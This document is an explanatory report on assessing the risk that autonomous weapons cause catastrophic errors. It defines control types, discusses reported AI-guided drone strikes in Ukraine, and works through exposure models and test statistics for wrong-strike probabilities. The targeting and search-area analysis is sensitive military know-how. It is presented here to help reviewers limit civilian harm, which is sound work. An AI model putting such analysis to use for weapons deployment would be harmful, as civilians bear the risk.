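# Freedom of action, learning and catastrophic error in autonomous weapons

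## What an autonomous weapon is and what counts as a catastrophic error

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Some have been in service for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles faster than a crew could react. Newer ones search for targets on the ground. Reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones that killed people after their software picked the final target.

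An autonomous weapon may attack something its operators never saw, at a time and place they did not choose, and keep attacking until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. In the worst case, it causes mass civilian deaths, heavy losses among friendly troops, or a wider war. Before launch, a weapons reviewer, safety engineer or commander has to judge how likely such an outcome is, starting with the part a person still plays in each attack.

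### Three types of control

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the American armed forces, classifies weapons by what the operator does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does the same, and its definition of an autonomous weapon is nearly the same as the directive's.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. For example, a pilot fires the American HARM missile at a radar whose position he knows or has good reason to suspect, and the missile then homes in on the radar on its own. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, classifies HARM as semi-autonomous because its seeker covers a small area for a short time, so a properly aimed missile should find only the radar the pilot intended. The classification therefore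 depends partly on the pilot's conduct, because the seeker may find something else if he fires the missile carelessly.

A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, works this way. The crew sets the criteria and switches the gun on. It then fires without waiting for the crew's command, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, but adds that operators must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

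Israel's Harpy has no such watcher. Operators launch this small drone towards an area where they suspect there are radars, and it circles until it finds one, then dives into it. They do not need to know where any particular radar is, and they may be unable to call the Harpy back once it is in the air.

None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, relies on a seeker that responds to radar signals. A land mine is even simpler, though the American directive excludes mines. When the Department of Defense issued the directive, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would incorporate AI (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Scharre makes the more general point that a machine's complexity is independent of how much a person controls it. A household thermostat, for example, runs fully autonomously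 while its owner is out. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports the ICRC's view that using AI only to navigate does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

The types are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft could therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the orders it operates under.

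The American directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether a person has still chosen the targets if the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so its wording may change.

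A reviewer does better to write down the weapon's freedom of action, meaning the area, time and set of targets within which it may attack without further approval. Two weapons with the same label can differ greatly in their freedom of action. When the tanks scatter, for example, the swarm's freedom of action grows from one formation to a whole area, while its label stays the same.

### Risk, and the two parts of effective control

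Risk combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, which is a fair guide to small, frequent mishaps but a poor guide to rare disasters.

Assessing the risk of catastrophe requires estimating how large a failure can get and how likely large failures are, as well as the average number of errors. Suppose an army launches 100 copies of a weapon in one operation. In one design, each copy independently has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking a wrong target. In another, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw shared by every copy makes all of them attack wrong targets. Both designs average one wrong attack per operation. The chance of ten or more wrong attacks in the same operation is below 1 in 10 million with independent faults, but 1 in 100 with the shared flaw.

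Control limits the risk, and Scharre divides effective control into two parts. Operators must be able to predict how the weapon will behave where they mean to use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that they can avoid those conditions. They must also be able to correct it when it fails anyway. Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, whatever the cause, in which the weapon no longer behaves as its operators intended.

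Weapons become harder to predict as they become more capable. A simple machine does few things, and a trained operator can learn most of them. A weapon that has to cope with varied terrain and targets needs software with more possible states than anyone can test. Scharre thinks it is misleading to call such machines unpredictable, because they may behave safely under most conditions. But nobody can verify their behaviour under all conditions, so operators are unsure where safe behaviour ends. He recalls the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when eight aircraft lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

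An operator's ability to correct a weapon's errors depends on the type of control. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each attack and waits for the operator, who can't undo a mistaken attack but can prevent the next one. A supervised weapon keeps operating while the operator notices the failure, understands it and acts. Scharre compares weak supervision to a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which gives an inattentive driver only an illusion of control. Even attentive people can be slow to find a fault. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, the operators were in the control room from the start but took eight minutes to discover a closed cooling valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open.

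Nobody can correct an autonomous weapon during a mission if it has no communications link. People can fix a fault before the next launch, but for the current mission they have to rely on their predictions of how the weapon will behave. This is a problem because a weapon sent to search widely and alone is also likely to meet more situations that nobody foresaw.

Designers can partly substitute for human correction by building in limits that people set in advance. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for further input. These limits stop a drone that strays or flies too long, but not one that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle within the permitted area and time.

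Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent semi-autonomous one, even if it errs less often than a person would. Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. The argument is sound for two weapons that differ only in human approval, but Scharre concedes in a footnote that he assumes the operator has enough information to make an informed decision. An operator who approves every target on a screen because there is no time to look at it adds little safety, so a semi-autonomous weapon used this way deserves much the same scrutiny as an autonomous one.

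### Error, unlawful intent and enemy misuse

An unintended engagement is an attack that hits people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, or that causes unacceptable collateral damage. A catastrophic error is one or more unintended engagements that cause mass civilian deaths, mass losses among friendly forces, or escalation to a wider war. There is no agreed threshold for how many deaths count as mass deaths. A reviewer should set one before the assessment starts, because a reviewer who chooses it afterwards will tend to pick one that suits the findings.

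An autonomous weapon can cause a disaster not only by misidentifying its target, the more obvious error, but also by attacking a target it has identified correctly. Scharre gives the example of an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. It finds and destroys an enemy radar, which would be a legitimate target in wartime, but nobody on its own side wanted an attack. That single strike could start a war, so the number of wrong attacks is a bad measure of this kind of harm.

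An error is a departure from what the operators intended, which distinguishes it from a crime. When a commander deliberately sends a weapon against a village, the weapon does what he intended, and perfect target identification would only make it more useful to him. Law and discipline have to deal with him, because testing the weapon's accuracy will not. The distinction matters in practice because people may take a low error rate as proof that a weapon is safe in general, even though it does not measure how the people giving the orders will use it.

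The use of autonomous weapons by an enemy, a militia or a criminal gang is also a separate danger. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* that such groups can easily buy or even build them. Her argument concerns who gets hold of the technology, which a reviewer assessing one army's weapon cannot address by narrowing the area it searches.

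Enemy interference with the army's own weapon does count as a cause of error. The American directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys and cyber-attack among the causes of failure, along with software bugs and human mistakes. If an enemy tricks a drone into attacking the troops who launched it, the attack is an error because those troops did not intend it. An estimate of the risk of error made on a test range, where nobody is trying to deceive the weapon, will therefore be too low for war.

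### What is known about use in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", with the Harpy a rare exception. Claims of their use have since multiplied. Russia has flown the V2U attack drone since February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports similar claims about Ukraine's own forces by Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister. He said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had lately tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

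The best-documented case is a strike of 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators directed a drone towards a particular gas station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks selected the target on the final stretch. Before reaching a tank, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three.

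The evidence that no person chose the final target is good but indirect. Drones of this type carried no antennas for remote control, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about half a dozen in which this one flew. The recovered computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code that listed which classes of object to attack. This evidence suggests that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it does not show what the operators had decided before launch. The account also depends heavily on officials from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

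Press labels vary accordingly. Ruberry (2026) called the drone fully autonomous in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, while Outlook India described the strike only as "reported". In November KPBS still wrote that humans remain in control for now, "albeit very remotely". Part of the disagreement is over what "autonomous" means. Under the American definition, the drone was semi-autonomous if the tanks at one chosen gas station count as a specific target group, and autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across. The public record does not show how far from that station the drone was free to search. According to the published account, the three people died because the drone hit a building it should have flown over, not because it misidentified a target.

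A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator. The manufacturer has disputed that the drones acted autonomously, and the dispute remains unresolved. Anews, a Turkish outlet, noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks, which is a reason to doubt counts of "autonomous strikes".

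It is clearer that weapons are becoming more autonomous than how autonomous they are now. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects that AI may be leading battlefield decisions by 2027. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions altogether.

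### The order of the judgement

A reviewer assessing whether a weapon could cause a catastrophic error should start with its freedom of action, because every later estimate depends on it. The area, the time and the permitted targets determine how many look-alikes the weapon will encounter. A look-alike is an object that is not a lawful or intended target but that the weapon's sensors could mistake for one. The misidentification rate is the chance that the weapon mistakes a look-alike it encounters for a target. This rate means little without an estimate of how many look-alikes there will be, because a rate that is harmless over empty sea may be intolerable over a town.

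The reviewer next estimates how much damage the weapon could do before anyone stops it. This depends on the time to corrective action, which runs from the start of the failure until a person stops or corrects the weapon, and on how much the weapon can destroy in that time. The reviewer has to count every copy in the air, since they may share the same flaw.

All of these figures describe the weapon that the engineers tested. If the model is frozen, its parameters do not change while the weapon is in use, so the weapon at least runs the same software that they tested. If the model learns during operation, this is no longer assured, because the model changes with data from the field and the weapon attacks again without a new test. The reviewer then has to determine how well the old estimates still describe the weapon before relying on them.

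The payload is the next consideration, and it can reverse a favourable assessment. An error rate that a commander could accept in a weapon with a small explosive charge may be unacceptable in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, because a single wrong attack could be catastrophic.

The last step is to set limits on the weapon or refuse it. The Department of Defense asks for risk to be reduced to "acceptable levels" that still let the mission succeed, rather than to the lowest possible level, which a commander could reach by never firing. A smaller area, a shorter flight, fewer copies or a narrower list of targets may reduce the risk enough. If the weapon is only safe enough under limits that make it useless, the reviewer should reject it.

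## How the area and time of search change the chance of a wrong strike

A weapon that may search a larger area and fly for longer will pass more objects that look like its target. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical.

### Four weapons with the same seeker

All four could carry the same seeker and targeting software. Scharre asks what would happen if the software began mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

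| Weapon | Search | Most wrong strikes per launch | What the operator knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A small area, in about 4.5 minutes of flight | One | Which radar he is attacking, and what surrounds it |
| Harpy loitering munition | A wide area, for over 2.5 hours | One | That there are probably radars somewhere in the area |
| Drone that needs approval (hypothetical) | A wide area, but it attacks only approved radars | One per approval | What each target and its surroundings look like |
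| Drone that needs no approval (hypothetical) | Possibly thousands of miles, in 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow | That there are probably radars somewhere in the area |

A HARM's pilot has picked out one radar, so he can consider things the missile cannot assess, such as whether the radar is in a city. The Harpy's operator can only judge whether radars in the area are worth attacking given the likely harm to civilians, and he may not know if one of them is beside a school. Even with a warhead no larger than the HARM's, the Harpy has far more opportunities to find something it should not attack.

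The two drones have the same range and endurance. One radios an image of each radar to a controller and fires only after he approves, so it searches widely but has little freedom of action. The other fires without approval, and a fault in its seeker can make it fire every missile on board at the wrong targets. The danger therefore comes from the time and area in which the weapon may attack without approval, not from a long flight in itself.

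Commanders are also more likely to send a drone than a Harpy on patrol during a crisis, because a drone can return with its missiles unused. Launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force, since it cannot return.

Scharre concludes that a Harpy is more likely than a HARM to find a wrong target, but he does not estimate by how much. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology had already published mathematics that a reviewer can use to estimate the difference.

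### The exposure model

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, modelled a small munition that searches for a target alone and destroys itself in its first attack. Look-alikes lie scattered at random, and the munition has a fixed chance of attacking each one it meets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, built the area up from the munition's flight. The swath is the strip of ground that the sensor covers as the weapon moves forward. In this report's terms:

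Area searched = swath width × speed × time

L = area searched × look-alikes per km² × misidentification rate

L is the average number of wrong strikes the weapon would make if it never ran out of ammunition.

A loitering munition with a swath of 10 km that flies at 185 km/h for 2.5 hours searches 4,625 km², an area equal to a square 68 km on each side. All the inputs in this example are assumed. If there is one look-alike per 100 km², the munition passes about 46 of them. If it mistakes 1% of them for targets, L is 0.46.

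The chance of a wrong strike is lower than 46%, because the average counts a mission more than once if the weapon would make several mistakes in it. Dividing the area into 100 equal patches gives each patch a 0.46% chance of a wrong strike, so the weapon has a 99.54% chance of crossing it safely. Multiplying that figure by itself 100 times gives a 62.9% chance of crossing them all safely. As the patches become smaller, the result approaches e^(−L), which is 63.0% here (e is about 2.718). If there is no real target in the area, the chance of at least one wrong strike is therefore 1 − e^(−L), or 37%.

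A second weapon has the same seeker but searches only 5 km² around a point its operator has chosen. On average it meets one look-alike in every 20 missions, and its chance of a wrong strike is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Both weapons have the same misidentification rate, so a test that measured only this rate would give them the same score.

The short flight explains only part of the difference. If the loitering munition flew for 4.5 minutes instead of 2.5 hours, it would still sweep 139 km² and have a 1.4% chance of a wrong strike. The rest of the difference comes from confining the search to a small area around a known point. Reviewers of a weapon that flies for only a few minutes should therefore also ask how much ground its sensor covers in that time.

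The assumed figures are lenient compared with those in the engineering literature. Multiplying the density of look-alikes by the misidentification rate gives 0.0001 wrong attacks per km² searched, while Jacques ran his simulations with rates of 0.005 to 0.05, 50 to 500 times higher. At his lowest rate, L for the wide search would be 23, and a wrong strike would be almost certain if no real target were present. Even the 5 km² search would produce a wrong strike 2.5% of the time. Jacques chose his rates as simulation inputs, so they are not evidence of how often any real weapon errs, but they do show that 37% is not a worst case.

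The right density depends on the target and the terrain. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks when a munition searches for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van around a highway intersection. Density can also vary during a single flight, and the equations of Kish and colleagues allow for this. Suppose 95% of the example's search area is open country with one look-alike per 100 km², and the remaining 5% is a town with one per km². L rises from 0.46 to 2.75, and the town accounts for 84% of it. A reviewer who saw only the average density for the region would not know that cutting the town out of the search would remove most of the risk.

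### What real targets do to the risk

So far the area has contained no real targets. If it contains one per 1,000 km², and the weapon recognises 90% of those it meets, then for each km² searched the weapon has a 0.0009 chance of attacking a real target and a 0.0001 chance of attacking a look-alike. Nine out of ten first attacks will be on real targets. Since a single-use weapon makes only one attack, its chance of a wrong strike falls from 37% to about 10%.

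The chance of a wrong strike is lower because the weapon usually destroys itself on a real target before it meets a look-alike it would mistake for one, not because the weapon has improved. The estimate therefore depends on how many enemy targets are in the area, which the operators may not know. With exactly one real target somewhere in the 4,625 km², the equations of Kish and colleagues give a 22% chance of a wrong strike, a 72% chance of a correct one and a 6% chance of no attack.

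A weapon that performed well early in a campaign can therefore become more dangerous as the campaign succeeds. Once most of the enemy's radars are gone, a newly launched weapon encounters about as many look-alikes as before but fewer real targets. Camouflage has a similar effect. If the weapon recognised only 30% of real targets instead of 90%, the chance of a wrong strike would double to 21%, because the weapon would fly past real targets and keep searching. After a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, defenders there propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse target-recognition software, according to Tom's Hardware.

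A reusable drone goes on searching after each attack, so real targets reduce its number of wrong strikes only by using up its missiles. With the same seeker and speed, a drone that searches for 12 hours covers 22,200 km² and passes 222 look-alikes. If no real targets are present and it has enough missiles, it makes 2.2 wrong strikes on average, with an 89% chance of at least one and a 38% chance of three or more.

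The chance of at least one wrong strike is a poor measure of risk for a drone that can attack repeatedly. It can't exceed 100%, so it barely rises once a flight is already long, while the expected number of wrong strikes, L, keeps growing by the same amount every hour. A reviewer should use L for such a drone and the chance of at least one wrong strike for a single-use weapon.

### Where the assumptions can fail

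The model treats each encounter as independent, which Jacques warns is not strictly true. In his example, a munition attacks three kinds of look-alike 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. These kinds make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the total, so the average rate is 10%. If one munition has already attacked an object by mistake, that object is more likely to be of the kind attacked 20% of the time, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%. If the first munition correctly left the object alone, the chance falls to 9.5%.

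This matters when a drone flies over the same ground more than once. In 12 hours, the drone in the example could cover the munition's 4,625 km² almost five times. If the seeker's errors on each pass are independent, the expected number of wrong strikes is still 2.2. But if the seeker always misidentifies the same 1% of look-alikes and never the rest, repeated passes don't add to the risk, and the expected number is 0.46. The true figure is probably between these two, since light, weather and viewing angle change from one pass to the next. The simple formula may therefore overstate the risk of patrolling a small area for a long time.

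An average misidentification rate can also understate the worst case. Suppose the rate averages 1% because it is zero on nine missions out of ten and 10% on the tenth, perhaps in weather that the software handles badly. The single-use munition's chance of a wrong strike then falls from 37% to 10%. The 12-hour drone still averages 2.2 wrong strikes per mission, but they all happen on the bad missions, with about 22 on each if it carries enough missiles. For a reviewer concerned with catastrophe, that is much worse than two or three on every mission.

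The density of look-alikes is also only an estimate. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes it from "readily available battlespace intelligence", which describes the area as it was when someone last looked. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h covers less than 4 km during the flight of a HARM, but 125 km in 2.5 hours and 600 km in 12 hours. A column of refugees far from the search area at launch could be inside it before the weapon runs out of fuel. If the density of look-alikes doubled halfway through the munition's flight, the chance of a wrong strike would rise from 37% to 50%.

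The operator's judgment at launch can go out of date in the same way. He may have been right that the area held enemy radars and few civilians, but the attack may come hours later. The model accounts for this only if the reviewer uses the densities expected during the flight, with a margin for anything that might move in.

### Landmines and unlimited time

A landmine is an example of a weapon with no time limit. It covers almost no ground and does not search, but people and vehicles come to it. In the model, the number of look-alikes that reach the weapon replaces the number it flies past. A simple pressure-triggered mine cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier, so its misidentification rate is close to 100%.

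If nine soldiers of the opposing army cross a mined spot for every civilian during a war, the mine has about a 10% chance of killing a civilian, because a soldier will probably set it off first. If the mine is still there after the soldiers have left and the farmers have returned, anyone it kills is likely to be a civilian. If one person crosses the spot every ten years on average, the chance that the mine has killed or injured someone is 63% after ten years and 95% after 30. The chance approaches 100% as long as the mine works and people keep crossing.

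A lower misidentification rate would delay a wrong strike, but if the rate is above zero and the search has no time limit, one will eventually happen. The same would be true of a drone that could recharge itself and patrol indefinitely.

Scharre, crediting John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares an autonomous weapon that has stopped responding to commands with a minefield. The weapon could disrupt operations even if it never attacked anyone, because its own side would have to stay away from it. Scharre calls this "accidental mining", and it could close off a much wider area than a minefield.

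### Using the time to look again

A longer flight can also make a weapon safer. A missile that reaches its target in a few minutes leaves little time to reconsider the strike, while a loitering weapon could circle back for another look, wait for a bus to leave or abandon the attack. If it uses its time this way, the misidentification rate should fall as the flight gets longer.

Requiring a second look could greatly reduce the chance of a wrong strike. Suppose the munition in the example attacks only after two looks agree. If the looks are independent, the misidentification rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a wrong strike falls from 37% to less than 0.5%, but the munition recognises only 81% of real targets instead of 90%. If a seeker that misidentifies a look-alike once does so again half the time, the chance of a wrong strike falls only to 21%. If it always repeats the error,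 the chance stays at 37%.

Jacques simulated a version of this rule in which a second munition had to confirm what the first had found. When false attacks were common, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38%. When false attacks were rare and the warhead was powerful, confirmation lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the pair rejected more real targets. These figures measure mission success, not the number of wrong strikes. The simulation also treats the two munitions' judgments as independent, although both fly the same path. Jacques recommends that munitions fly offset paths or approach from different directions to make their errors less alike.

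The counter-argument therefore holds only if the second look adds information, the weapon has a rule for breaking off when the two looks give different results, and the extra time goes into checking rather than searching a larger area. A second look adds information only if it involves a different angle, another kind of sensor or a real change in the scene. Waiting for bystanders to leave helps only if the weapon can detect them, and a seeker that responds only to radar signals cannot detect a bus. If a second look halves the misidentification rate but the longer flight doubles the area searched, L stays the same.

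Kish and colleagues calculated how strict a munition's sensor should be at each point in its flight to give the best chance of hitting a single real target. If there is no limit on wrong strikes, the sensor should be strict at first, because an early mistake ends the search, and then become steadily less strict as the remaining search time shrinks. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. A munition built this way would be most likely to attack a look-alike it met in the last minutes of its flight, when the operator's information was also oldest.

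Capping the chance of a wrong strike makes the sensor's behaviour more even and may only slightly reduce the chance of hitting the target. In one case Kish and colleagues worked out, a munition with a fixed sensor setting is expected to pass 25 look-alikes while it searches for one target. The setting that hits the target most often, 53.5% of the time, also produces a wrong strike 32% of the time. A stricter setting reduces wrong strikes to 20% and still hits the target 48% of the time. The trade-off depends on the sensor they assumed, but a designer told only to maximise hits has no reason to look for a stricter setting.

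### How much freedom current weapons have

Drones with "target lock", which many Ukrainian units now use, are at the low end for both area and time of search. An operator marks a target on the drone's camera image, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the link. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* names two drones with such guidance, the Hornet and the LITAVR. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* adds that the software takes over for the last seconds of the flight. A drone flying at an assumed 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. If the software could stray to anything within a strip 50 metres wide, the search area would be 0.014 km². Even with ten look-alikes per km², a thousand times the density in the worked example, the chance of a wrong strike would be about 0.14%.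 The bigger risk is probably that the operator marked the wrong object.

The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, had somewhat more freedom. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. No operator could confirm these attacks, but the route kept the drones to places where military aircraft were likely to be.

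The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia probably comes next, since its operators chose the gas station but let the software select the final target. Its exact place in the order is uncertain because nobody has published how far from the station it could search.

A drone has still more freedom if its operator guides it to an area and it then searches for a target on its own. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes this method, and warns that if a drone is sent 200 km on its own, an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The danger depends on when the drone may attack. With the seeker and densities of the worked example, a drone allowed to attack anywhere along those 200 km would sweep 2,000 km² and have an 18% chance of a wrong strike if it met no real targets. If it could attack only in the last 25 km², the chance would be 0.25%.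 Both drones would navigate the same distance alone, so range is a poor guide to freedom of action. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching camera images to stored pictures of the terrain, but this gave them no freedom to choose a target.

Weapons that reportedly search for and choose their own targets, such as Russia's V2U drone, have the widest searches, but the evidence about them is weaker. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study published by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN in November 2026, says that Russia already uses drones and missiles that can lock on to a target automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator. It cites Ukrainian intelligence reports for drones and cruise missiles that search for and select their targets, but its introduction describes these as something Russian developers are still working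 towards. Investigators have found the same small Nvidia computer in the V2U, in an upgraded Shahed drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. The three could therefore run similar software, but the shared computer doesn't show that they have similar freedom to attack.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, does not think that autonomy has gone this far. He says that every system on the battlefield still keeps people heavily involved. Fedorov, the former defence minister, dates autonomous attacks to 2024, but those attacks would fit Zhluktenko's account if they were trials or rare exceptions.

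The Harpy also belongs at the wide end, and its endurance is public. The accounts of the newer weapons do not give the area they may search or how long they may keep attacking. A reviewer can rank the weapons roughly from these accounts but cannot calculate L.

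## How to estimate how often the weapon mistakes its target

The worked example has so far used an assumed misidentification rate of 1%. For a real weapon, engineers estimate the rate by presenting objects that resemble the target to the seeker and counting how many the weapon would attack. A short test cannot rule out a dangerous rate, and even a long one may leave out the conditions in which the weapon performs worst.

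### What a clean test can show

A trial here is one encounter with a look-alike. Encounters with real targets do not count, because a seeker that recognises 300 tanks in a row may still mistake every bus for a tank.

A seeker that makes no mistakes in n trials may still make them at some rate. One that errs once in 200 encounters on average, for example, has a 61% chance of completing 100 without a mistake. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, it is very close to 3/n.

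| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the misidentification rate | Chance of a wrong strike at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5% |

The last column applies to the loitering munition that searches 4,625 km² with no real targets present. After 300 clean trials its true error rate may be far below 1%, but the test doesn't show that. It would take about 13,800 clean trials to support the claim that the chance of a wrong strike is no more than 1%.

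The weapon that searches only 5 km² needs much less testing. After the same 300 error-free trials, its chance of a wrong strike is at most about 0.05%. An army that cannot run a longer test can therefore get some of the same assurance by narrowing the search area.

One mistake raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate of 1% takes about 475 trials instead of 300. In practice, engineers will try to fix the fault and test again, as they should. But the earlier clean trials tested different software, so counting them assumes that the fix broke nothing else. Repeated attempts can also produce a clean result by chance. A seeker with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake. If a manufacturer tests 20 versions this poor, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every test, including those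 of abandoned versions.

### Why range trials are weaker evidence than they look

Suppose a test range has 30 civilian vehicles and a drone flies past each of them ten times. That makes 300 encounters, but if the seeker can tell a particular bus from a tank on one pass, it will probably do so on the next. A formula from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent trials:

Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

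Here m is the number of passes per vehicle and r is the correlation between passes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 encounters count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every pass of the same vehicle gives the same result, the 300 encounters count as only 30.

Encounters on the same day also share the same weather. The previous section's example included a seeker that made no errors on nine missions out of ten and erred 10% of the time on the tenth. A one-day test has a 90% chance of missing the bad conditions, however many vehicles the engineers test that day. They would need to test on 29 randomly chosen days to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad day. A simulator can run millions of encounters, but if it renders snow inaccurately, every encounter in snow will have the same flaw.

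The objects on the test range also have to resemble those the weapon will meet. When the example's search area included a town, the town made up 5% of the area but accounted for 84% of the risk. A test in open country would leave most of that risk unexamined. The U.S. Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, requires a weapon to have been shown to be reliable "under realistic conditions", but no range can fully reproduce a town in wartime, with frightened civilians on the move.

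Armies could correct a poor estimate by monitoring weapons in service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The ten projects came from more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is. Even an army that monitors its weapons will miss some errors, because a munition that destroys itself may leave no record of what it hit.

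### Why the rate rises in war

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists causes of failure that a simplified test leaves out, such as civilian objects that resemble targets, surroundings that change after launch and enemies who interfere with the weapon.

Surroundings change even without enemy interference. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that a model becomes less accurate as a war alters the places and uniforms it learned to recognise. They offer no measurements, but Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, show that models with equal scores on a standard test can perform very differently elsewhere. They compared two image classifiers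 that both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. One had learned from ImageNet's own training pictures and the other from 400 million captioned images from the internet. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, the ImageNet-trained model scored 32.6% and the internet-trained one 72.3%.

Newer models make fewer errors on changed images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six kinds of distortion that were unlikely to appear even in the vast collections of web images used to train models. The distortions still caused many errors, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. That result is encouraging for autonomous weapons, although classifying distorted photographs is very different from finding a tank under trees.

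Figures for military targets are scarcer. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures come from officials and describe an older system. They measure how often tanks were correctly identified, not how often look-alikes were mistaken for tanks. Failing to recognize real targets still raises the chance of a wrong strike, as camouflage does.

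A random test may include no rare objects. If one look-alike in 1,000 is an ambulance, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. A seeker that attacked every ambulance, and nothing else by mistake, would have a misidentification rate of only 0.1%. Even 30,000 random trials would include only about 30 ambulances. The reviewer should instead list the objects that the weapon must never attack and have engineers test each kind separately, with about 300 error-free trials for each kind that needs an error bound of 1%.

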